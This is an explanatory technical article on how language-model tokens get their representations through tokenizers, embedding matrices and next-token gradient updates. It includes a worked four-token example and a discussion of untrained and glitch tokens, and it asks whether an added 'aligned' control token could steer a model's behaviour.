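# How tokens get their meaning in language models, and whether control tokens can set behaviour

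## Tokens, embeddings and base models

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary contains words, pieces of words, single bytes and some special symbols, each with an ID number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes each vocabulary entry's probability of coming next. A program picks one entry, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. A chatbot writes its whole answer this way.

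Besides tokens for ordinary text, a model's vocabulary includes symbols that developers add to mark where a document starts or where a user's message ends. Tokens like these, meant to steer or structure the output, are called control tokens. If one token can mark the end of a message, perhaps another could switch on good behaviour, which would be a shortcut for AI safety. Whether it could depends on how a token comes to affect a model, and the name a developer gives the token has almost no influence on that.

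### One sentence through a model

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's tokenizer library, uses the example "tiktoken is great!". The tokenizer for the GPT-4o models splits this sentence into six tokens, "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Each space belongs to the word that follows it. The tokenizer returns the tokens' IDs, which are 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0.

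These numbers are only labels, and they differ between vocabularies. The string " +" has the ID 1343 in the vocabulary of the GPT-3 models, 489 in GPT-4's and 659 in GPT-4o's.

Each ID then picks out a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes this step as a lookup in a matrix with one vector for every vocabulary entry. Here, E is that matrix, and a token's input row is its vector in E, usually called its input embedding. The lookup uses only the ID, not the letters "i" and "s", so if a developer renamed token 382 "banana" in the documentation, the model's computation would not change.

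OpenAI keeps the weights of its GPT-4o models private, so the sizes given here are from an open model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model of nominally 7 billion parameters with a vocabulary of 250,624 entries and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The model's matrix E therefore holds about 1.03 billion numbers.

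The model passes the six vectors through a stack of layers, 36 in this K2-Horizon model. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into each position, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. Information about word order enters separately, because the lookup gives " is" the same row wherever it appears. The output at the last position is a vector h, the hidden state, which is again 4,096 numbers long and depends on all six tokens.

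To get from h to a prediction, the model uses a second matrix, U, which also has one row per vocabulary entry. The score of a token as the possible next one is the dot product of its output row with h: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p = softmax(Uh), or for a single token j, p(j) = exp(u_j · h) / Σ_k exp(u_k · h)

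So a token has two vectors. Its input row influences whatever comes after it, and its output row determines how likely the model is to produce it. A control token that the developer always places in the prompt, and that the model never needs to write, acts only through its input row.

In some models the two rows are the same. With tied embeddings, U reuses the numbers of E, which saves many parameters in a small model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and about 9% in the version with 2.8 billion. The Qwen3 models tie their embeddings only in the smaller sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, and untie them from 8 billion on, while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 untie them at every size. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*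 (2026), tying remains standard in many small and medium models, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. All six K2-Horizon models are untied.

A tied row serves as both the input and the output vector for its token, but it resembles an untied output row more than an untied input row. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, by fitting the best linear map between their matrices. After the fit, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output rows and 0.53 with the untied input rows, where 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which weakens the comparison a little, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering.

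### The vocabulary comes first

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. They usually use byte pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from a data-compression technique. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts all neighbouring pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare ones stay in pieces. Each merge adds one symbol to the vocabulary, so the developer sets its size by choosing when to stop. Many current tokenizers, including K2-Horizon's, start from bytes instead of characters so that they can encode any text.

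This process relies on counting and doesn't involve the neural network. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the tokenizer is typically a separate component that developers train with its own algorithm on a smaller dataset. The *K2-Horizon* team built its large tokenizer from about 25 gigabytes of text, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens. The two bodies of text may not match, so a vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data.

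Developers also add entries to the vocabulary by hand. According to Phuong and Hutter, they usually build the vocabulary from text first, then append a few special tokens, such as one for the beginning of a sequence and one for its end. K2-Horizon's tokenizer has 256 special IDs. Of these, 50 have a function, such as marking tables or the parts of a code repository, and 206 are reserved slots with no function yet. Spare entries like these are common. Land and Bartolo explain that they let developers fine-tune a model later (train it further on a smaller chosen dataset) without changing its tokenizer.

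Adding one token is therefore trivial to engineer. The developer takes a free ID, or creates one and appends a row to E and, if the model is untied, another to U. However, *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that replacing or substantially altering a trained model's tokenizer requires extensive further pretraining to preserve performance. The layers have adapted to the old rows and have not been trained with the new ones.

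A hand-made token also differs from the text people use to refer to it. *Control Tokens*, a page in Mistral AI's documentation, gives the example of the marker for the start of a user's instruction. In an early format, the marker was the ordinary text "[INST]", which the tokenizer might split into three tokens. Any user could also type it into a message and break the format. Mistral then replaced the text with a new ID introduced at fine-tuning. Users cannot type that ID because it corresponds to no string, and the documentation keeps the familiar spelling only for readers' convenience.

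### Pretraining, base models and post-training

Before training, the rows of E and U hold arbitrary starting values, and so do the weights of the layers. Pretraining changes them by a single rule applied an enormous number of times. The model computes probabilities for the next token of some real text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next:

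loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the text so far is "tiktoken is" and the next token is " great". If the model gave " great" a probability of 0.2, the loss at this position is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms); if it gave 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. A model that spread its probability evenly over K2-Horizon's 250,624 entries would have a loss of about 12.4 at every position. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch of text. Each token's row is among those parameters, so the text in which a token occurs shapes its row.

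This loss measures only how well the model predicted the text, not whether the text is true, useful or an example of good conduct. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. If it is given the opening of a news report, it continues the report. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on a quiz sheet, depending on which looks more like the text it learned from.

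The assistants that people talk to have gone through further training stages, together called post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 2 7B released a copy of the model after each stage. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to the base model, using the same next-token loss on examples of good responses. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses where one is better than the other, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. This order is customary but not necessary, since one line of OLMo 3 models applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

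Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any such phase, typically with data that is more specialised than in pretraining and more plentiful than in the final stage. Midtraining for K2-Horizon's largest model used about 1.9 trillion tokens.

Base models and assistants are less distinct than they were. *K2-Horizon* included 32 million conversations in its pretraining data as plain text, in dozens of layouts, some with labels such as "User" and "Assistant" before each turn. A base model trained on such a corpus has learned from a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training begins. It is still a base model because it has only learned to predict its corpus, in which helpful answers are one kind of text among many.

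### What a token means to a model

Here, a token's "meaning" is only the difference it makes to what the model predicts. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise version of this idea, representing a prompt's meaning for a given model by the likelihoods the model assigns to all possible continuations of the prompt. Two prompts have the same meaning for a model if it assigns every continuation the same likelihood after either prompt.

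This makes differences in meaning measurable. To compare two prompts, u and v, we sample some continuations from each and compute the log-likelihood of every continuation after u and after v. The distance between the prompts is the average absolute difference between the two log-likelihoods, per token. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 samples from each prompt were enough for a good estimate, and that the distances from large models agreed well with human judgments of sentence similarity. Comparing only the next token worked much worse, because common words such as "The" are likely after almost any prompt. To measure the effect of a single token, we compare a prompt that contains it with the same prompt without it. A distance of zero means that the token has no effect in that prompt.

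Whether this amounts to meaning in the philosophical sense is disputed. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey. Others reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which text reveals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

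The narrow definition is enough for questions of control. However, a distance above zero shows only that a token has some effect, which may not be the one its name suggests. For example, a token that makes a model write gibberish has a large effect by this definition.

### A token named "aligned"

Suppose a developer wants a base model to behave well, so they add a token to its vocabulary and place it at the start of every prompt. They name the token "aligned", which is AI researchers' term for a system that does what its developers or users intend. Will the model's continuations be any better?

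The model's training text includes the English word "aligned" in sentences about wheels, planets and company strategy as well as AI. The input rows for the word's tokens reflect those uses, and typing the word into a prompt makes the model use those rows. The new token takes nothing from them, because it has its own ID and its own row, and only people see that its name resembles the English word. "Embedding a control in the model" can mean three quite different procedures, and what happens next depends on which one the developer means.

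If the developer adds the token without training the model on it, the new embedding row keeps the numbers the software initialised it with. Any effect the token has on the output is then an accident of those numbers and how the layers respond to them.

The developer might instead train the whole model on text that contains the token, placing it before examples of good behaviour and leaving it out elsewhere. This can happen during pretraining or in later fine-tuning. Training then changes the token's embedding row and the model's layers together, so the model can learn new ways of responding to the token. It can learn only what the labelled text shows, so if "aligned" were placed before recipes, the token would come to mean recipes.

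*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) leaves every existing weight unchanged and trains only the new token's vector. In a model the size of K2-Horizon's 7B, that means adjusting 4,096 numbers out of 9 billion, about one in 2.2 million. Because the other weights are frozen, the vector can only draw out behaviour the model is already capable of. This restricts a base model less than it may seem, since its training text included careful and honest writing along with everything else.

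## How a token's representation is learned from text

Two of the three ways to add an "aligned" token depend on training, which changes the token's row until it has a useful effect. Training also produces the rows of ordinary words this way. The idea behind this comes from linguists in the 1950s, who proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This is now called the distributional hypothesis.

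Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As we collect more text, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same surroundings, apart from odd sentences such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. Many sentences about having one's eyes examined contain "oculist", but hardly any contain "lawyer". Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", and suggested using differences in distribution to measure differences in meaning. He considered only how often people would produce a sentence with "lawyer" in it, not whether it would be true, and the next-token loss has the same limitation.

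The British linguist J. R. Firth gave the idea its slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957). His example was "ass", which in one of its uses often follows "you silly" and "don't be such an". Firth counted a word's habitual neighbours as only one part of its meaning, alongside its grammar, its sound and the social situation where people use it.

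Words with opposite meanings can end up with similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold", for example, occur in many of the same sentences, and so do "safe" and "unsafe".

### A table of associations

The word2vec program turned the hypothesis into a training method. One version of it, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word two vectors, **w** for its role as a word and **c** for its role as a neighbour of other words. Training raises the dot product w · c for pairs that occur close together in the text. For every real pair, it also draws k random neighbours and lowers the word's dot product with each of them.

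Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out where this tug-of-war settles. Let #(w,c) be the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain each member, and |D| the total number of pairs. Writing x for w · c, the part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · log σ(−x)

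where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The first term grows as x rises and the second grows as x falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w · c = log( #(w,c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they occurred independently. For example, if one word occurs in 1,000 of a million pairs and the other in 2,000, they would be expected to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is about 3.0. With k = 5, the dot product should be about 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

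We can therefore picture a huge table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour, and a shifted PMI value in each cell. The training program looks for two much smaller matrices whose product approximates this table, without ever building the table itself. This is what "implicitly factorising" the table means.

Words get similar vectors because of this compression. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table would have had almost 36 billion cells. At 500 dimensions, word2vec has only about 190 million numbers to reproduce it. That is too few to store each cell separately, but giving similar vectors to words with similar rows saves space.

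The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every cell. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments with k = 5, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 36% at 500 dimensions and by about 7% at 1,000. The errors are mainly on rare pairs because the objective gives more weight to frequent ones. Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words a high dot product, although it clearly works in practice.

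A next-token model has no random pairs to push down, so its table is slightly different. Given enough dimensions, the scores settle where the softmax reproduces the real frequencies:

u_j · h = log P(token j comes next | context) + a constant

The constant is the same for every j, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Each row of this table corresponds to a whole context instead of a single word. Two contexts with similar continuations should get similar hidden states, and two tokens that follow the same contexts should get similar output rows.

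*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) tested this with an artificial language, where the right answer is known in advance. The language had 48 token types arranged in groups of synonyms, and each next token depended on the previous three. A model with tied embeddings learned from 500,000 examples of a context and its next token, with no information about the groups. The distances between its token vectors correlated highly with the differences between the tokens' contextual distributions. Those differences were measured by Hellinger distance, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. This is good evidence that prediction alone can recover such groups, though natural language is much less regular.

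The result depends on each context having several possible continuations. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes a line of theory in which this variety of possible next tokens aligns the representations of different contexts. In the paper's own experiments, each context has a single correct answer, and the semantic structure is only temporary.

A token's place among the others doesn't depend on its pairing with any one of them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) examined regular patterns in co-occurrence counts. For example, the chance of finding two month names together might depend only on how many months apart they are. The geometry these patterns produce appeared in both word-embedding models and transformers, and it persisted when the counts were substantially altered. The paper's explanation is that many words produce the geometry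 collectively. If so, removing the sentences that link two words may leave their vectors roughly where they were.

### The two gradient rules

At each training step, a row moves a small distance against its gradient, the direction that would raise the loss fastest. The learning rate sets that distance, although optimisers for large models also rescale it.

Both rules follow from the loss at one position. Substituting the softmax into −log p(correct token) gives

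loss = −u_correct · h + log Σ_k exp(u_k · h)

To get the rule for output rows, we differentiate with respect to the output row of some token v. The first term contributes −h if v is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second contributes h multiplied by v's probability. Together,

gradient for u_v = (p_v − 1[v is the correct token]) · h

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The correct token's output row moves towards h, and it moves further if the model had given that token a low probability. Every other output row moves away from h in proportion to its token's probability. Suppose " great" is correct and had a probability of 0.2. Its row moves towards h with weight 0.8, and all the other rows in the vocabulary share a push of 0.8 in the opposite direction.

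A softmax probability is never exactly zero, so every output row changes at every step. In the K2-Horizon model, each predicted token produces a gradient for all 250,624 rows, although most of these gradients are tiny. *Statistical embedding* (2021) explains that input vectors take little computation to learn, but output vectors take a lot because the full method has to go through the whole vocabulary for each training example. Negative sampling avoids this by updating only the correct word and a small sample of the others, according to *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014).

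The rule for input rows starts with the gradient for the hidden state:

gradient for h = Σ_k p_k u_k − u_correct

The sum is the average of all output rows, weighted by their probabilities. Training therefore moves h towards the correct token's output row and away from this average. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, then works back through the layers to compute gradients for the input rows of the tokens in the context. All other input rows get zero gradient, because they were not used in the prediction and changing them could not have changed the loss.

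*JEFL* (2021) writes out the updates to the input and output rows for a small model of the word2vec type. Each step updates the output rows for the entire vocabulary, but the input rows only for the words in the context. Large transformers have the same asymmetry. Land and Bartolo point out that in an untied model, the input row of a token absent from training changes only through weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly as training proceeds.

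A token's output row therefore reflects the contexts that come before the token, while its input row reflects how the token helps to predict the text after it. A control token in the prompt acts through its input row, so its effect depends on the text that followed it in training.

In a tied model, each token's single row gets both input and output updates, but only the output updates come at every position. This fits Lopardo and colleagues' finding that tied rows look more like untied output rows than untied input rows.

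### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is "cats", "dogs", "sleep" and "late", and the training text is two sentences, "cats sleep late" and "dogs sleep late". To keep the arithmetic short, the model has no layers, so h is the input row of the latest token. Each vector has two numbers. Each training step goes through both sentences, adds up the changes, and uses a learning rate of 0.5.

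The input rows start at (1, 0) for "cats", (0, 1) for "dogs" and (1, −1) for "sleep", so "cats" starts closer to "sleep" than to "dogs". All four output rows start at (0, 0), so every token starts with a probability of 0.25.

In the first step, the model sees "cats" and the correct next token is "sleep". The output row of "sleep" moves by 0.5 × 0.75 × (1, 0) = (0.375, 0), and each of the other three moves by (−0.125, 0). The two sentences contain three more predictions: "dogs" to "sleep", and "sleep" to "late" twice. After adding those, the output rows are:

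- "sleep": (0.125, 0.625)
- "late": (0.625, −0.875)
- "cats" and "dogs": (−0.375, 0.125) each

The input rows have not changed yet. All the output rows were zero at the start of the step, so the correct row was the same as the average.

In the second step, the model gives "sleep" a probability of 0.26 after "cats", and "late" a probability of 0.43. It wrongly favours "late" because the input row of "cats" happened to start near the input row of "sleep", and "late" does follow "sleep". The weighted average of the output rows is (0.18, −0.17). Subtracting this average from the output row of "sleep" gives about (−0.06, 0.80). Training adds half of that to the input row of "cats", moving it to (0.97, 0.40). The same calculation moves "dogs" to (0.10, 1.19).

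| Steps done | "cats" input row | "dogs" input row | "sleep" input row | Cosine, cats and dogs | Cosine, cats and sleep | p("sleep" after "cats") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (1.00, −1.00) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (1.00, −1.00) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 2 | (0.97, 0.40) | (0.10, 1.19) | (1.24, −1.34) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 3 | (1.06, 0.81) | (0.27, 1.41) | (1.33, −1.49) | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
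| 4 | (1.14, 1.02) | (0.37, 1.54) | (1.38, −1.58) | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.91 |

After four steps, "cats" and "dogs" point in similar directions, and "cats" has lost its accidental resemblance to "sleep". The rows for "cats" and "dogs" converge because training adjusts each to help predict the same next token, even though no part of the calculation compares the two.

The input row of "late" never changes, because no token follows it in either sentence. The output rows of "cats" and "dogs" change at every step even though neither is ever the correct answer, and they stay identical to each other.

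### What the layers contribute

In the toy model, the rows had to hold everything the model learned. In K2-Horizon's 7B model, the two matrices hold about 2.05 billion of roughly 9 billion parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the layers. The layers' weights get gradients from every prediction, whichever tokens are in the context, so what they learn about using rows is shared across the vocabulary. This is also why it can be enough to train one new vector without changing the layers.

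The layers settle which sense of a word applies. Firth noted that "light" contrasts with "dark" in some phrases and with "heavy" in others. The token " light" has a single input row, trained on both uses. Attention brings in information from earlier words, so after "my suitcase is very" the hidden state at " light" can represent weight instead of brightness. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) likewise distinguishes static methods such as word2vec, which give each word one vector, from transformer-based methods, which usually give a word more than one. Harris had already warned that we cannot assume a word has a single or central meaning.

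A model also needs its layers to account for word order. If it only added up the rows for the tokens in its context, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same prediction. The artificial language in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* has a next-token rule that depends nonlinearly on the order of the previous three tokens, so a model that only summed rows could not follow it.

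Layers also combine the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split. In "tiktoken is great!", the first word is split into "t", "ikt" and "oken". Each piece has an embedding row shaped by all the text in which that piece occurred, and none of the three rows means "a tokenizer library". Attention can first combine all three at the position of "oken". A label written in ordinary words can therefore have an effect even if it is not a single token, provided the layers have learned to combine its pieces.

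Some evidence on this division of labour comes from comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed the output matrices of three open models without running the models. He used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. For each of the 30 strongest directions, he listed the 20 tokens that score highest when the hidden state points along it. He then measured how similar those tokens' output rows were by averaging the cosine similarity between pairs, which he calls the Vocabulary Cluster Score.

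The scores of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B differed by less than 0.003 in all 30 directions, and the token lists were identical. Miyashita concludes that Gemma learned to follow instructions through changes elsewhere in the network. That is plausible, but the comparison covered only 30 of 2,304 directions, so the rest of the matrix may have changed.

Tuning left the main structure of the output rows almost untouched in Gemma, but changed it more in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Several directions that had favoured brackets and punctuation in Qwen's base version favoured words from various languages after tuning, and the score of one of them fell from 0.33 to 0.23.

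### How often a token occurs

Under the gradient rules, a token's frequency affects how both its input row and its output row are trained. The input row gets a gradient only when the token appears in the context, so a common token's row gets far more training than a rare one's. The output row moves towards a context only when the token is the correct answer, and is pushed away from the context the rest of the time.

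These differences are visible in finished models. Land and Bartolo calculated measures from the rows of OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, and compared them with the number of times each token occurred in that data. The measures tracked the counts across ten orders of magnitude.

Very common tokens also shape the output matrix as a whole. Miyashita found that the strongest direction in the output matrix of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favours punctuation and words such as "the", "and", "to" and "for". These tokens are prominent because they are among the most frequent in English text.

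Miyashita's most striking result is that two of Gemma-2-2B's strongest directions favour English words spelled with the long s, a letter resembling an f that printers used before the nineteenth century. The Vocabulary Cluster Score for these words was 0.88, the highest in the study. The best score in GPT-OSS-120B was 0.30, and clusters of Korean characters in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 0.65. He infers that Gemma's training data contained enough digitised old books to have a dominant effect on the matrix.

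The opposite explanation, that the long-s tokens cluster because they are rare, is at least as likely. Land and Bartolo list long-s tokens among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma model, though Gemma-2 came later and may have been trained on different data. Under the output rule, rare tokens could form a tight cluster without sharing any text. When a token is almost never correct, almost every update pushes its output row away from the hidden states. The rows of other rare tokens are pushed away from the same hidden states, so they all drift the same way. Shared pushes also kept the output rows of "cats" and "dogs" identical in the worked example.

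A high cluster score is therefore consistent with the training corpus containing either a lot of old text or very little. Counting the tokens in the corpus would show which is true, but Google has not released Gemma's corpus, and Miyashita worked only from the weights.

The same gap affects his main safety claim. Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B favour vocabulary that he considered too offensive to print. Because these directions are strong, he attributes this to over-representation in the pretraining data. The rows here are only loosely clustered, with scores below 0.20, so a shared drift among rare tokens is a less natural explanation. But the loose clustering is also weak evidence that the tokens came from one body of text. If a whole offensive phrase has its own vocabulary entry, it was probably common in the text used to build the tokenizer, which need not match the model's training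 data.

The comparison between versions is better supported because it needs no assumptions about the corpus. The offensive clusters appear in both the base and the instruction-tuned Qwen model with similar scores, so post-training did not remove them from the output matrix. How often the tuned model would produce those words also depends on the hidden states its layers compute, which Miyashita's method does not examine.

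## What a model does with a token it never saw

A token can be in a model's vocabulary without ever occurring in its training text. Researchers call such a token untrained, and call a token under-trained if it occurred very rarely. Under the two gradient rules, an untrained token's input row in an untied model never gets a gradient, while every prediction pushes its output row away from the current hidden state.

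### The input row

Without a gradient, the input row keeps its random starting values unless the developer applies weight decay to it. AdamW, the usual optimiser for large models, multiplies each decayed parameter by (1 − learning rate × decay) at every step, whatever its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, this factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps,

0.99997^100,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05

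so the row has about 5% of its starting length and still points in its random direction.

A random vector shrunk to 5% of its length can keep much more than 5% of its effect, because many current models rescale vectors before each layer. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by √(mean of x² + ε), where ε is a small constant such as 0.000001. A vector of 4,096 numbers with length 1 has a root-mean-square size of 1/64, or about 0.0156. At 5% of that length, the size is 0.00078. RMSNorm brings this back up to about 0.61, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary vector, so the first layer would still receive the random vector at 61% of normal strength.

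Longer training runs shrink the row to almost nothing. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the decay formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with a public corpus. The model had 251 input rows with lengths below a millionth, and none of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus. Every token that did occur had a row length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is a tiny part of the 5.13 trillion tokens used in training, so some of the 251 tokens may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. But 250 of the rows had almost the same length, about 3 × 10^−12, as the formula predicts for rows that only decayed.

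RMSNorm can't scale a row this short up to normal size, because ε is now far larger than the row's mean square. In the middle of a prompt, such a token is close to a blank. The first attention layer fills its position with information from earlier tokens, and the model continues. At the start of a prompt, there are no earlier tokens to supply that information.

Developers apply weight decay differently. Land and Bartolo report that the first OLMo model had no weight decay, while OLMo v1.7 applied it to the embeddings and had near-zero rows for untrained tokens. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affects only the weights used in a given step, so unused rows stay short but don't shrink to zero.

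### The output row

A token v that never appears in training is never the correct answer, so each prediction changes its output row u_v by −(learning rate) · p_v · h, where p_v is the probability the model gives the token and h is the hidden state. Hidden states vary around an average, and the accumulated changes move u_v in the direction opposite to that average. The score u_v · h becomes strongly negative in typical contexts, so p_v falls and the model learns never to produce the token. The changes are proportional to p_v, so they shrink as it approaches zero.

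The output rows of untrained tokens drift in a similar direction, like the rare tokens' rows described earlier, but they aren't necessarily short. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that 92% of a sample of 979 tokens with near-zero input rows had output rows longer than 0.3 times the vocabulary's median. They also generated 16,384 tokens of Mongolian and Telugu text with four models, and none of those tokens had a near-zero input row.

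With tied embeddings, a token has one row for both input and output. Training updates that row through the output layer even if the token never appears in the data, which keeps the row at an ordinary length. Liu, Sun and colleagues looked for near-zero rows in 291 open model repositories, counting only tokens that the tokenizer can produce from text. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. When a tied model's prompt contains an untrained token, the layers receive a vector of ordinary length that they never received as input during training.

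A model receives almost the same vector for every untrained token. *To See the Unseen* (2026) measured this in Google's Gemma 3, whose vocabulary includes 99 deliberately unused tokens. At all four sizes tested, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, these tokens' vectors were more alike than those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens. The similarity was greatest in the smaller models. If a developer renamed two of the unused tokens "aligned" and "misaligned", they would probably have much the same effect.

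### SolidGoldMagikarp

Untrained tokens became widely known by accident. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " guiActiveUn". Their embeddings were among the closest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

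Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings. It returned "distribute" for the first, "182" for the second and "reception" for the third. An older instruction-following version of GPT-3 responded with claims that it hadn't heard, spellings of unrelated words, or insults. People began to call such strings glitch tokens.

The two researchers then ran all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary through similar prompts and narrowed them down to 374 that the models had trouble repeating. About 241 of these were pieces of ordinary words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". Such pieces are well trained but rarely appear alone. The other 133 or so produced the strange behaviour.

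A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced many of the strings to their sources. Several were the names of Reddit users who had posted huge numbers of messages in a forum for counting upwards. Others came from video game logs and the code behind online shops. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer was built partly from text of this kind, but that such text was largely missing from the more carefully selected data used to train the model.

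They called this a possible, partial explanation, and said they had no good argument for why the tokens lay near the centre. The gradient rules explain why these rows, which received almost the same updates, resemble each other. The rules alone don't predict that the rows will be near the vocabulary's average, because that also depends on how the developer initialised them and applied weight decay.

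### Measuring under-trained tokens

In 2024, Land and Bartolo measured this systematically. They ranked each model's vocabulary by an indicator computed from the weights. For untied models the indicator was the length of a token's input row, and for tied models it was the cosine distance between a token's row and the average row of tokens known to be unused.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three repetitive prompts. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives 19 examples using the token, and leaves the last output for the model to fill in. The model gives a normal token a high probability. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in all three prompts.

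Typically, 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary failed this test. Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7 and found that its indicators also tracked the real token counts. When they tested all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens, the model could not repeat 191 of them, and 175 of those were in the indicator's top 2%.

Apart from vocabulary size, tokens fail mainly because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data. GPT-2 and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J's training data probably differed more from the text used to build that tokenizer. Of 999 suspicious tokens tested in each model, 67 failed in the largest GPT-2 and 200 in GPT-J. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Similarly, only 10 tokens failed in GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the dataset used to build its tokenizer, while 178 failed in OLMo v1.7, which reused that tokenizer with other data.

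This test can mislead for control tokens because it measures whether a model can write a token, and a token that fails it completely can still have a strong effect in a prompt. In Jamba, a model from AI21, the start-of-text marker has rows that clearly show training, but its highest probability in the test was about 10^−8 because the model had seen the marker at the start of its texts and never had to produce it.

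A special token can be trained even if the developer never used it. Land and Bartolo often found signs of training in tokens such as the marker for a masked word. They suspect that code and tutorials about language models spell out the marker's name, and that some tokenizers convert it into the special ID.

Other counts of glitch tokens are much higher. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,895 across seven models, whose three tokenizers have 182,517 entries between them. It counts a token as a glitch if a model could not repeat it, spell it with hyphens or give its length in characters. Models can misspell well-trained tokens or miscount their characters, so this figure is not a count of untrained tokens.

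### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models still have untrained rows, but the condition of those rows varies greatly. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared untrained rows with ordinary ones in four open models. In three of them, the untrained rows it used were padding, added to round up the size of the matrix. In MiniCPM5-2B, they belonged to 478 reserved tokens.

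| Model | Median length of untrained input rows | Median length of ordinary input rows |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
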